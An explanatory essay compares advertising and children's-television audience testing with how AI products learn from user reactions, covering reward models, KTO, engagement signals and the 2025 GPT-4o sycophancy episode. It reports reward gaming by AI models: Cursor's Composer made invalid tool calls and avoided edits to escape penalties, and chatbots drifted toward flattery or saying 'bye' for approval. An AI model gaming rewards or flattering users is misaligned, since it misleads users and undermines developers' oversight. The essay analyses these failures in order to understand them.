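Companies that sell these methods describe them more confidently. The founder of Junbi.ai, which tests advertisements, said "Your brain is bad at lying" in TNW's *YouTube ads are about to get way more effective with AI-powered neuromarketing* (2024), an article written for a startup programme the company had joined. He cited an experiment in which ten advertising creatives graded their own and each other's work inside a scanner. They gave themselves the highest marks, and their scans suggested that they meant it, so scanning them revealed no hidden opinion.

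*The Body Knows* says that facial coding and skin conductance can predict which advertisements people will prefer with 81 per cent accuracy. That figure comes from an experiment with six cosmetics advertisements and a small sample of Chinese women, and the article concedes that the findings do not generalise. BlueSky Thinking's *The Black Mirror Future Of Marketing* presents the work of Genevsky and colleagues as "mind reading" that could make conventional research obsolete. It also inserts a reference to EEG into a quotation from their paper, although they used fMRI. The paper itself suggested that brain measures could complement behavioural ones.

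The evidence supports the narrower claim that brain activity averaged over a few dozen people sometimes predicts a crowd's behaviour a little better than those people's answers do. None of these studies identified a desire that a particular person had concealed. Even when a forecast works, researchers may not know why. After the quitline study, Falk said that the brain seemed to be responding to important features of the advertisements, but "we're not sure what these features are yet".

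Politicians have bought these services too. In November 2015 the New York Times reported that Enrique Peña Nieto's 2012 presidential campaign in Mexico had measured voters' brain waves, heart rates, skin responses and facial expressions. It also described a congressional candidate's digital sign in a Mexico City office building, where a camera filmed passers-by and software classified their expressions so that the campaign could adjust the images or wording. Unlike laboratory participants, who give consent, the passers-by probably did not know about the camera. The readings must also have been poor, since people may frown for reasons unrelated to the sign. It is unknown whether the adjustments won any votes.

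### Predicting the response without a panel

Some companies no longer need participants for each test. The makers of Junbi.ai used their library of eye-tracking and other data to build expoze.io, which predicts where people will look in an image or video, with what they say is 95 per cent accuracy. Junbi.ai adds scores for how noticeable the brand is and how easy the advertisement is to process, breaks the video into quarter-second segments and gives a traffic-light rating. These are predictions of attention, so a green rating does not show that an advertisement will increase sales.

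*TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), a model built by researchers at Meta, predicts the brain activity that an fMRI scanner would record from someone watching a film. It combines three existing AI models, one each for text, sound and video, with a further network trained to turn their outputs into predicted brain activity. TRIBE won the 2025 Algonauts competition, in which 263 teams tried to predict brain responses to films.

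Its successor, TRIBE v2, came out in May 2026. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on about 450 hours of scans from 25 people and testing it on 695 others. In the best-quality test data, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice the figure for a typical participant's own scan. One person's scan contains a lot of noise and individual variation, so a good model's predictions can be closer to the group average than most individual scans are. Meta has publicly released the code and the trained model.

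A model that can predict brain scans may still fail to predict behaviour. In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) ran TRIBE on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos. They compared the overall strength of the predicted brain response in each second with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replayed most. After they allowed for position in the video, the average correlation was 0.058, which was not statistically different from zero. Loudness did about as well, at 0.040. The predictions did not track total views or likes either, but that test was weak because all the videos were already popular.

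One of their checks shows a risk of training models on replay data. They fitted a second model to predict replays from TRIBE's predicted brain activity, and it reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos left out of its training. They got the same correlation without the brain predictions, by predicting each video's replays from the average pattern in the other videos. The model had learned little more than which parts viewers tend to replay across many videos, such as the opening.

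Sahu and Pandey think TRIBE fails because it learns an average response and loses the individual variation that behaviour depends on. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of Genevsky and colleagues, in which the shared response is what forecasts how a crowd will behave. It may matter more that the output Sahu and Pandey used covers only the cortex, which leaves out the nucleus accumbens. TRIBE v2 does predict deep structures, but two to three times less accurately than the cortex.

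If a later model did predict behaviour, an optimizer could test far more clips than it could by scanning people. Comparing 1,000 one-minute clips with 30 viewers each would take 500 hours in a scanner. At the €15,000 to €20,000 an hour that TNW quotes, that would cost €7.5 million to €10 million, and few advertisers would pay even a tenth of that. Sahu and Pandey needed 6 to 13 minutes on a graphics processor to run TRIBE on each clip, so 1,000 clips would take roughly 100 to 220 processor hours. A company could spread that work over many machines and finish in an afternoon.

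An optimizer could also do more than rank finished clips. Let f(x) be the predicted response to a video x. Because f is a neural network, software can calculate its gradient, ∇f(x), which shows how a small change to each pixel or sound would alter the prediction. It can then revise the video repeatedly:

new x = x + η∇f(x)

where η sets the size of each step. A dial group can tell an editor that one scene scored lower than another, but it cannot supply a direction of improvement for every pixel. Neuroscientists already use a related technique, feature visualization, to find which images a model associates with a given brain region. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied it to Meta's model and recovered preferences that neuroscientists had already found in real brains.

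The same power makes errors more dangerous. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.4 with real brain responses, which correlate at 0.5 with views. If the model's errors are unrelated to what makes people watch, its predictions will correlate at only 0.2 with views and explain 4 per cent of the variation. An optimizer that makes thousands of revisions will favour whatever raises the prediction, including patterns that have no effect on a human brain. A laboratory panel would expose that mistake, because real people would not respond.

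A panelist who finds an advertisement frightening or dishonest can also say so in the discussion afterwards, and the client may hear it from behind the one-way mirror. With a model that predicts only brain activity, the client gets no such warning. It is also unclear whether a law protecting people's brain recordings would apply, since the advertiser would not have recorded anyone.

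## What AI systems record and how they learn from it

Companies that run AI products rarely need to recruit a panel, because people react to their systems while using them. Some of these reactions are deliberate ratings, some are things people do for their own reasons, such as rewording a question, and some are signals people barely control.

### Ratings, behaviour and the body

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes comparing versions of ChatGPT by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, their choices between two replies shown side by side, and their patterns of use. OpenAI also added the votes to the training reward for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained models on the hearts people can attach to its Meta AI chatbot's replies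 and tested those models with the public.

Such ratings are scarce. Only about 0.1 per cent of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. The ratings can also be uninformative. Chai, an app for talking to invented characters, asked users to rate 5 per cent of replies from one to four stars. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, found that 84 per cent of the ratings were four stars. Favouring replies likely to earn four stars made no clear difference to how long people chatted.

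Behavioural data is far more plentiful. Chai recorded whether people kept chatting and whether they pressed a button to get a different reply. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the coding tool Cursor turned programmers' responses into rewards for its Composer model. But someone has to decide what each action means. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training software, describes a setup that marks a coding suggestion as rejected if the programmer does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A good suggestion would therefore be marked as rejected if the programmer spent 11 seconds checking it. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes an experimental assistant that also searches a user's later activity for signs that the user was stuck, and treats those moments as times when it should have offered help.

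Return visits are closer to what a company wants, but they come late and depend on much besides any one reply. Meta therefore used them to choose another signal to train on. New users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still using Meta AI in the second week. Thumbs-up votes were more weakly related to continued use, so Han and colleagues trained on hearts. This was only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more inclined both to press hearts and to come back.

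The closest AI equivalent to a dial trace comes from Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They paid 59 online workers to question chatbots while software recorded their mouse position and, through a webcam, their gaze about ten times a second. Given only the text of two replies, a model predicted which one the worker would prefer 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Adding gaze and mouse data raised the figure to 64 per cent. That figure may be too high, because the researchers used all their data to pick the 50 most useful measurements before testing the predictions on parts of the same data. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through long replies.

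Robotics researchers have used brain signals as rewards. When people notice a mistake, EEG can pick up a characteristic response called an error-related potential. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that such signals sped up the training of a robot arm to reach past obstacles. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), many earlier systems needed calibration for each person, which makes them hard to use on a large scale. Other teams have tried facial expressions, which are as ambiguous in training as in advertising research.

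### Hume AI and tone of voice

Commercial claims about tone of voice go well beyond the published detail. Hume AI, which sells a conversational voice system, says the system recognises frustration, excitement, hesitation and 48 other emotional expressions in speech. The company says it optimized the system for user satisfaction "through reinforcement learning for human expression". An earlier product description said the system "learns from users' reactions". According to The Decoder, chief executive Alan Cowen said at the 2024 launch that an AI learning from "proxies of human happiness" could update its knowledge with every new person it talked to.

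If that is literally true, customers' voices supply the reward and the system changes as they talk to it. But the product descriptions don't define satisfaction or explain how a customer's reaction would reach the training process. Other accounts suggest a less direct process. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* cites a report that experts annotated emotional cues in real conversations to train the company's models. Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, an investor's profile, describes a technique that adjusts outputs towards the preferred qualities of a human voice. If so, the reward could come from a model of how people like a voice to sound rather than from the customer's live reactions.

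In January 2026, Google DeepMind hired Cowen and several engineers from Hume AI as part of a licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). Hume AI now offers its measurements to other developers as a reward signal for their own voice models, according to its *Emotional intelligence is a training time property not a prompt*.

| Reaction signal | Use in AI products |
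|---|---|
| Thumbs, hearts, stars, side-by-side choices | Documented at OpenAI, Meta and Chai, in some cases only in live trials |
| Retries, leaving, responses to code edits | Documented at Chai and Cursor |
| Return visits | Documented as a way to compare versions at Chai |
| Tone of voice | Advertised by Hume AI |
| Mouse movements and gaze | Research only |
| Facial expressions and brain signals | Research only, mainly with robots |

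### Training against a reward model

Developers often begin with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. They train a reward model to give each reply a score, r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are the replies, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each reply a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring one a 73 per cent chance.

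The developer then trains the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out:

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

π is the probability that the model in training gives to each possible reply y to a prompt x. π₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. E is the average over prompts and the replies the model in training produces, so the first term is the average reward. KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the new model's replies, and is zero when the two models are identical. β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the old model.

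The penalty exists because a model trained on reward alone may stop producing grammatical text. It limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. In theory, the best model under this formula multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a chatbot gives a plain answer 90 per cent of the time and the same answer with an affectionate goodbye 10 per cent of the time. If the reply with the goodbye scores one point more, its probability rises to 23 per cent when β is 1, and to 86 per cent when β is 0.25.

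Meta applied this method to advertising text. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, took pairs of old advertisements that differed only in their wording, labelled the text with the higher click rate as preferred, and trained a reward model on those labels. They then used the reward model to train a language model, AdLlama, to rewrite advertisements. They added a length penalty because AdLlama otherwise tended to write text that was too long.

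Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. Advertisers given AdLlama had a click rate 6.7 per cent higher than those given an earlier model, roughly 3.3 per cent instead of 3.1. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than 1 to about 13 per cent, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The earlier model had learned to imitate selected advertisements, so the trial shows that training on clicks beat imitation, but not that AdLlama's text beat what people write unaided. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady signal.

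The Meta AI experiment combined three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Han and colleagues kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, a hearts weight of 0.1 drew 9.7 per cent more hearts than a weight of 0, and a weight of 0.3 drew 28 per cent more. Average helpfulness scores fell by 4 per cent at 0.1 and by 16 per cent at 0.3. The paper's introduction says that the models gained up to 28 per cent more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16 per cent fall in helpfulness.

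The model with the highest setting sometimes said goodbye for no reason. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 per cent of its replies, up from 0.72 per cent. People often press a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. Training therefore made the model say "bye" more often because the word accompanied approval, though it may not have caused it. Similarly, a dial reading in an audience test may still reflect an earlier joke.

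### Learning from single labels

A heart or a click marks one output as good without comparing it to another. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, to learn from such labels without a separate reward model. The name refers to Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

For each labelled reply, the software first calculates how much more likely training has made it:

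r = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

It then compares r with a reference point, z₀, which estimates how far the model has moved in general (the KL term again). The value of the reply is:

- λ_D·σ(β(r − z₀)) if the label is good
- λ_U·σ(β(z₀ − r)) if the label is bad

Training adjusts the model to increase these values, which makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the general shift. The two λ weights set how much good and bad labels count. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting good labels 10 to 15 times as heavily as bad ones when there are ten bad labels for every good one. β controls how quickly the values level off.

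Because σ is almost flat at both ends, a reply with a very high or very low r has little influence on training. This can protect the model from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down pressed by mistake, but it can also make training ignore a correct label that is hard to learn from. In one test, KTO still outperformed a leading method that needs paired examples, even after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good examples.

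The phone maker OPPO uses KTO in Xiaobu, an assistant with more than 150 million monthly users. Xiaobu shows a few suggested questions when someone opens it. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels the whole set good if the person taps any suggestion and bad if they tap none. It doesn't label each suggestion separately because people may ignore a good one that sits in a poor position or next to a better one. It also gives less weight to very active groups of users, who would otherwise dominate the data.

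In an A/B test against ordinary KTO, their version raised the click rate from 0.95 to 1.61 per cent. OPPO has fully deployed it and periodically retrains it on recent data. That data comes from people choosing among suggestions that the previous model helped to write, so the loop can drift as the radio serial could. A click also shows only that a suggestion attracted someone, not whether the answer was useful.

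### Learning from what people write next

Users' replies carry more information than taps. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to classify user messages from over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5 per cent of the messages tried a request again with some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, and only 1.25 per cent gave praise. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent were retries with feedback. Chatbot users often give their reasons without being asked, whereas Little Annie's interviewers had to ask listeners for theirs.

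Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used the complaints to produce training pairs. An AI model rewrote the unsatisfactory reply using what the user had said next, and training then favoured the rewrite over the original. For requests without a complaint, the team summarised the user's past conversations as a profile, generated 64 replies and had a reward model choose the best and worst for that profile. Models trained with either method followed instructions and suited the user better than the comparison models did. The team found that it had to filter the data for quality. The experiments used logged conversations, and the resulting models were not a released product.

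Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispensed with both rewrites and reward models. Suppose someone asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The software shows the same model the complaint and recalculates how likely it would have been to write each word (strictly, each token, a word or part of a word) of its original reply. For token i, the training signal is:

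A_i = log(π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens)/π(y_i | x, earlier tokens))

where o is the user's next message. The signal is negative for the unwanted words after "yes", because they become less likely once the model has the complaint. Training lowers their probability for the next such request.

The researchers applied this to 14,000 real conversations. The model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent on a test in which another AI model compares its answers with a rival model's. A smaller version gained more on that test, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding questions. The method depends on the user being right, because a user who objects to a correct answer gives the model much the same kind of evidence as one who spots an error. The tests do not show how often this matters in practice.

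Complaints and behaviour may be useful for different purposes. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that training on behaviour mainly improved which products an agent recommended, while training on users' objections mainly improved how it responded to them.

### Choosing between finished versions

An A/B test can also steer a system without altering any model during the test. OpenAI first runs automated tests and safety checks on a candidate model, and experienced staff try it by hand. OpenAI then runs an A/B test with a small number of users, and staff decide whether to release the candidate. The test result affects which model everyone else gets and which one the developers build on next.

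Chai made a similar choice within each conversation. Its chatbot wrote four possible replies, a reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. Irvine and colleagues trained the reward model on user behaviour. In one version, they labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages, so a reply could count as a failure even if the user stopped for an unrelated reason.

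They then compared several chatbots, each with a different reward model, with one that had none, and measured retention, the share of new users still chatting after 30 days. The figures below are relative improvements.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
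| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that produced the longest conversations did the least for retention. A company that chose a model by conversation length alone would have picked the wrong one for its own commercial aim, and neither column measures whether the conversations did people any good. Reactions also depended on more than the words. When the team deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3 per cent shorter.

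### Training on a simulated audience

A developer can also replace real users with simulated ones. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), the system in training writes several replies at the same point in a conversation, and a second program simulates the user's next message and emotion after each one. The software scores a positive emotion +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. Training then favours the replies that improved the simulated user's mood more than the alternatives did.

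*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) scores the emotion in synthetic speech without using a listener's reaction, real or simulated. Software measures how closely the emotion in each synthetic voice clip resembles that in a recording of a person, then pairs the best match with the worst. If the difference is large enough, the pair becomes training data. About 21,600 of the study's 165,700 pairs came from this emotion score. Training on them may make the voice sound more natural.

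Simulation takes few resources and spares real people from bad early versions. But as with predicted brain responses, a model can learn to exploit the simulator's errors. Jackson and colleagues had trained Composer mainly in simulated coding environments and considered that very successful, because software can imitate a computer well. They found the programmer much harder to imitate, which was their main reason for also training on real users.

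### Speed, scale and editorial control

No experiment has run a dial test and an AI training loop on the same material, so any comparison has to rely on separate cases.

| | Dial tests | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Luntz drew his advice from one evening's session | Cursor could release a retrained model every five hours |
| Versions | Reagan's team tested three advertisements from about a dozen | Chai compared four replies for every message |
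| People | Commonly 30 to 40 a session | Chai's retention tests had at least 10,000 users per group |
| Control | An editor or client decides on each change | An algorithm makes the changes, and staff usually approve the finished version |

Cursor's speed is well documented but unusual. AdLlama was trained only once, on old data, and Jiang and colleagues left repeated rounds for future work. Dials also record reactions far more often than chatbots do, since a chatbot typically gets one label for a whole reply, or none. AI developers can act on reactions sooner, but they usually know less about which moment caused a reaction, except in experiments like the one with gaze and mouse data.

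The difference in the number of versions is larger than it looks in the table. Han and colleagues trained for about 10,000 steps, each with 128 examples and four candidate replies per example, or roughly five million scored replies.

A huge user base can yield a small and unrepresentative panel. Every member of a dial group supplies readings, but a million Meta AI prompts produce only about 1,000 hearts, and these cluster in certain uses, such as emotional bonding with the chatbot and personal writing. Because hearts are so rare, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 9.7 per cent gain ran from about 1 to 19 per cent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treated each prompt as independent although one person may have sent many.

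Products differ most in editorial control. Advertisers had to select each AdLlama text before anyone saw it, so they kept much the same role as a politician choosing from tested phrases. Cursor's team tested each new model and released it if it had not become significantly worse. Nobody approved the individual adjustments, and doing so would have been pointless because a person can't interpret a small change to one of a model's billions of numbers. The radio producers knew they had cut the hymns, but Han and colleagues found out that their model had become more cheerful only by reading sample conversations and running a program that classifies tone.

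People still control the scoring rule, and at Cursor they had to correct it. The software at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program for reading files. Composer therefore learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later, it began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The team noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

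Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users, who have work to finish and will complain. That is plausible for code, which either runs or fails. In their A/B tests of an improved model, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1 per cent and the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.3 per cent. User complaints are a weaker protection when a chatbot gives personal advice, because a user who gets a pleasant but mistaken answer may have no reason to complain.

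## When attention and approval miss the purpose

A child who enjoys a television programme but learns nothing from it has no reason to complain. The Children's Television Workshop, the New York producer of *Sesame Street*, faced this problem in the late 1960s, when it wanted to prepare three- to five-year-olds for school, especially those from poor families. Children watching at home could change channels or wander off at any moment, so the programme had to hold their attention, but attention alone would not prepare them for school.

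### Eyes on the screen

The workshop measured attention with a method called the distractor. Horne (1973), who worked on the programme and reproduces its internal memos, describes the method in *Guidelines for better children's television programming*. One child at a time sat three or four feet from a television playing a black-and-white recording. Off to one side, a second screen of about the same size showed colour slides that changed every 7.5 seconds. Researchers continuously recorded when the child's eyes were on the television. The projector held 80 slides, enough for ten minutes, and started at a different slide for each child so that no scene always competed with the same attractive picture. The combined records formed a trace of attention without the children having to rate anything.

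In Horne's account, which is closer to the source, researchers and producers studied the graphs to work out which elements attracted children and which lost them. Some retellings instead describe two children watching together, slides changing every seven seconds, and a rule that producers would broadcast an episode only if it held attention 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Horne's figures for show 167 would be hard to reconcile with a strict pass mark for each segment, because the introduction and theme song got only 62 per cent. A cartoon about the letter V and a violin got 60 per cent on its first appearance in that show and 96 per cent on its second, so the score depended on more than the cartoon.

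The best-known material the workshop dropped after testing was "The Man from Alphabet", four five-minute films about a bumbling spy in a trench coat. Three of the films held children's attention well in tests before the first broadcast. Horne's table gives them average attention scores of 84, 78 and 73 per cent, compared with 87 and 72 for two recordings of *Captain Kangaroo*, a successful commercial programme, and 65 for *Misterogers*.

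The films failed because children didn't understand them. According to Muppet Wiki's *The Man from Alphabet*, a fan-written history that cites several books on the programme, the spy's constant blunders confused children, who missed the lessons and didn't clearly grasp that his young helper was the one solving the problems. Edward Palmer, the workshop's head of research, judged the effective educational content "virtual nil". David Connell, the executive producer who had created the films, advised shelving them and called them "Connell's Folly". The gaze records alone would have given him a fair case for keeping the films.

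### Writing the goals down first

The workshop could reject films that held children's attention because it had already decided what children should learn. In the summer of 1968 it held five three-day seminars with teachers, psychologists, writers and television producers. By 31 December, more than ten months before the first broadcast, its researchers had turned the results into a list of goals. They worded many of these as actions that could be observed, which made them testable. One was "The child can recite the alphabet" rather than "the child knows the alphabet." Another was that a child shown an apple with a bite missing could say that someone had been eating it.

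The researchers sent the list to the producers and to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an outside organisation that would evaluate the programme nationally. They then tested 68 four-year-olds at New York day-care centres to find out what children already knew. The results gave the producers a starting point that gaze data could not have supplied.

While the programme was in production, researchers tested comprehension separately from appeal. They might freeze the picture and ask a child what a character would do next, or replay a scene without sound and ask what was happening. In December 1970 they showed 26 children three short films about a couple called Larry and Phyllis, which were meant to teach cooperation. The children watched with interest and mild amusement, but many could not say the word "cooperation" or remember it from the films. The researchers advised making the word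 clearer and showing why cooperating solved the couple's problem.

These tests were lenient, as Horne acknowledges, because children who expect questions pay closer attention than they would at home. A pass was therefore hard to interpret, but a film that failed to get its point across in the test was unlikely to do so at home.

Entertainment could also distract children from the lesson within a single scene. Most of the ten children who watched the film "Emperor's New Gong" in 1973 were fascinated by the gong and by a salesman hitting his head, but few understood the story. To find such cases, the workshop had judges rate whether the entertaining parts of each segment helped or hindered the teaching. For its reading series, *The Electric Company*, researchers reflected a beam of light off children's eyes to see whether they were looking at the words on the screen.

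After the actor who played the shopkeeper Mr Hooper died, the writers decided that the character would die too. According to the encyclopedia article *Sesame Street*, the researchers asked not only how closely children would watch the episode, but also whether they would follow the story, how parents would respond, and whether any child would be upset afterwards or during the following week.

Producers had the final say over the programme and sometimes went against the data. Horne admits that most of the findings were not well validated, because the workshop preferred to spread its research over many production questions. His claim that producers based about 90 per cent of production decisions on research feedback therefore shows how much they relied on the findings, but not whether the findings were right.

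### What the outside evaluation found

*The First Year of Sesame Street* (Ball and Bogatz, 1970) reported the ETS evaluation, which began with 1,124 children and retested 943 of them after the season. Of those 943, 731 were from disadvantaged backgrounds, according to Buckingham's *Measuring and debating effectiveness*. Children who watched most appeared to learn most, and they learned best what the programme showed most often.

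But heavy viewers may have differed from light viewers in other ways. A parent who turns on an educational programme every day may also be more likely to practise letters at bedtime. ETS had encouraged some families to watch, which created a second comparison, but the encouragement could also have changed how parents helped their children.

In a 1975 book, Thomas Cook and his colleagues reanalysed the data. Among children who had not been encouraged to watch, they found gains only in recognising letters and numbers and in relational skills, such as telling which of two things is bigger. Even those were very small or not statistically significant. In disadvantaged families that had been encouraged, parents spent less time reading with their children. Cook also argued that better-off children were more likely to watch, so the programme was probably widening the gap between rich and poor in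 the skills it taught.

ETS and the workshop strongly disputed this conclusion. Ball and Bogatz replied that closing the gap had never been a goal. Buckingham finds this implausible, because the workshop's co-founder, Joan Ganz Cooney, had reported to a funder in 1970 that the programme was succeeding in putting disadvantaged children on an equal footing. The dispute exposes a weakness in the workshop's method. It had written precise goals for letters and numbers, but its public aim of helping all preschoolers, "particularly disadvantaged preschoolers", was ambiguous, so people could still argue about what it had meant when the results became awkward.

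The tests were also proxies, since ETS assessed a narrower set of goals than the curriculum contained. The workshop had at first put off most social and emotional goals, partly because they were harder to measure. Good results on such tests don't show that a programme improves a child's self-esteem or attitude to other people.

Later evidence on learning is more favourable. Education Week (1995) reported a study in which children who had watched *Sesame Street* and similar programmes between the ages of two and four did better on reading, mathematics and vocabulary tests up to three years later. The workshop commissioned the study but, according to the researchers, did not influence its design or conclusions. Mares and Pan (2013) combined results from many studies in richer and poorer countries and found positive effects on literacy and numeracy, knowledge of the world and social attitudes.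 It is reasonable to conclude that the programme teaches, although Cook's doubts about the first-year evidence were serious.

Few producers did as much research as the workshop. Many makers of children's educational media use little or no research, or perhaps test only whether a pilot is appealing, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Science in Educational Media*.

### More looking, no more understanding

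In *The relationship of visual attention to children's comprehension of television* (1979), Lorch, Anderson and Levin tested whether children who look more at *Sesame Street* also understand it better. They showed a 40-minute version of the programme to 72 five-year-olds, half of whom had toys in the room. Children without toys looked at the screen 87 per cent of the time and children with toys 44 per cent, according to Hartman's *The interrelationship between visual and auditory attention and children's comprehension of television* (1980). The two groups understood the programme equally well.

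Yet within each group, children who looked more understood more, even when the questions were about things the programme conveyed only in sound. Lorch and her colleagues suggested that understanding led to attention, with children half-listening while they played and looking up when the programme made sense to them.

A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose three children in each group score 40, 60 and 80 on a comprehension test. The children with toys look at the screen 34, 44 and 54 per cent of the time, and those without toys look 77, 87 and 97 per cent of the time. In each group, the child who looks most understands most. Average looking is 43 percentage points higher without toys, but the average comprehension score is 60 in both groups.

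Hartman repeated the test with 60 five-year-olds, adding a third group that had a record playing in the room. Children with nothing else to do again looked nearly twice as much as those with toys, and again understood no more. More looking was associated with better comprehension of segments that made their point in pictures, but had little relationship to comprehension of those that relied on sound. Both studies were small. With 36 children in each group, the original experiment would usually have missed a difference of a third of a standard deviation, so its result rules out a large benefit from extra looking but not a modest one.

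Lang Rust, who analysed the workshop's distractor records, found that children looked less at segments whose soundtrack made sense without the picture. Some of them may have looked away because they could follow by ear. If so, an editor who cut whatever lowered the gaze score would remove material that children understood. Rust studied only visual attention, and Horne warned that Rust's findings did not deal with learning.

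Meta's researchers took a similar risk when they trained a chatbot on heart reactions because users who gave more of them were more likely to return. To test such a link, researchers need to raise the signal deliberately and measure the outcome separately, as in the toys experiment.

### Presenters and pilots

Baggaley disagreed with the producer who wanted to fire a low-rated presenter, again because the producer hadn't checked whether viewers learned from him. As Mitchell quotes him, Baggaley thought it debatable how far moment-to-moment appeal could predict overall learning. He added that researchers knew little about how to tell a meaningful shift in the ratings from a random one, so the producer was about to fire the presenter over figures that might have been partly noise.

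Low scores can still be useful, as *Sesame Street*'s pilots showed. For five days from 21 July 1969, the workshop broadcast hour-long trial episodes to 70 homes in Philadelphia. Children loved the Muppets, but street scenes with only human actors bored them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The first episodes of ‘Sesame Street’ were tested on city preschoolers* (2026). So the producers put Muppets on the street with the actors. In show 167, segments with both held an average of 84 per cent of children's attention, compared with 77 per cent for segments with only Muppets.

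The test had found a real fault, and the version that became a hit was different from the one the children had rejected, so the programme's success doesn't show that the test was wrong. Stories about misjudged pilots are also subject to selection bias, because people retell the surprising successes and forget the programmes that tested badly and deserved to.

Suppose networks test 200 pilots, of which 20 would become hits, and the test correctly classifies 70 per cent of both hits and failures. It will wrongly reject six hits, each of which could become an anecdote against testing, and correctly reject 126 failures. A pilot that tests well has a 21 per cent chance of being a hit, compared with less than 5 per cent for one that tests badly, so the test is useful despite the six mistakes. To judge a real test, a network would have to broadcast some of its rejected pilots unchanged, which it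 has little commercial reason to do.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when approval influences both how a model is trained and whether it is released. The update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

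The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a change to how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the votes probably increased sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. The company called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the votes contributed.

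Weights alone can produce such a change. Suppose the main signal gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' votes give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the votes make up a fraction w of the total reward, then:

candid reply = 1.0(1 − w) + 0.2w

flattering reply = 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w

The candid reply scores higher as long as w is below 0.3. Above that, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the candid reply higher by the same margin. The numbers are invented, but they show why a signal that is useful in small amounts can do damage when its weight grows or when other changes weaken whatever balanced it.

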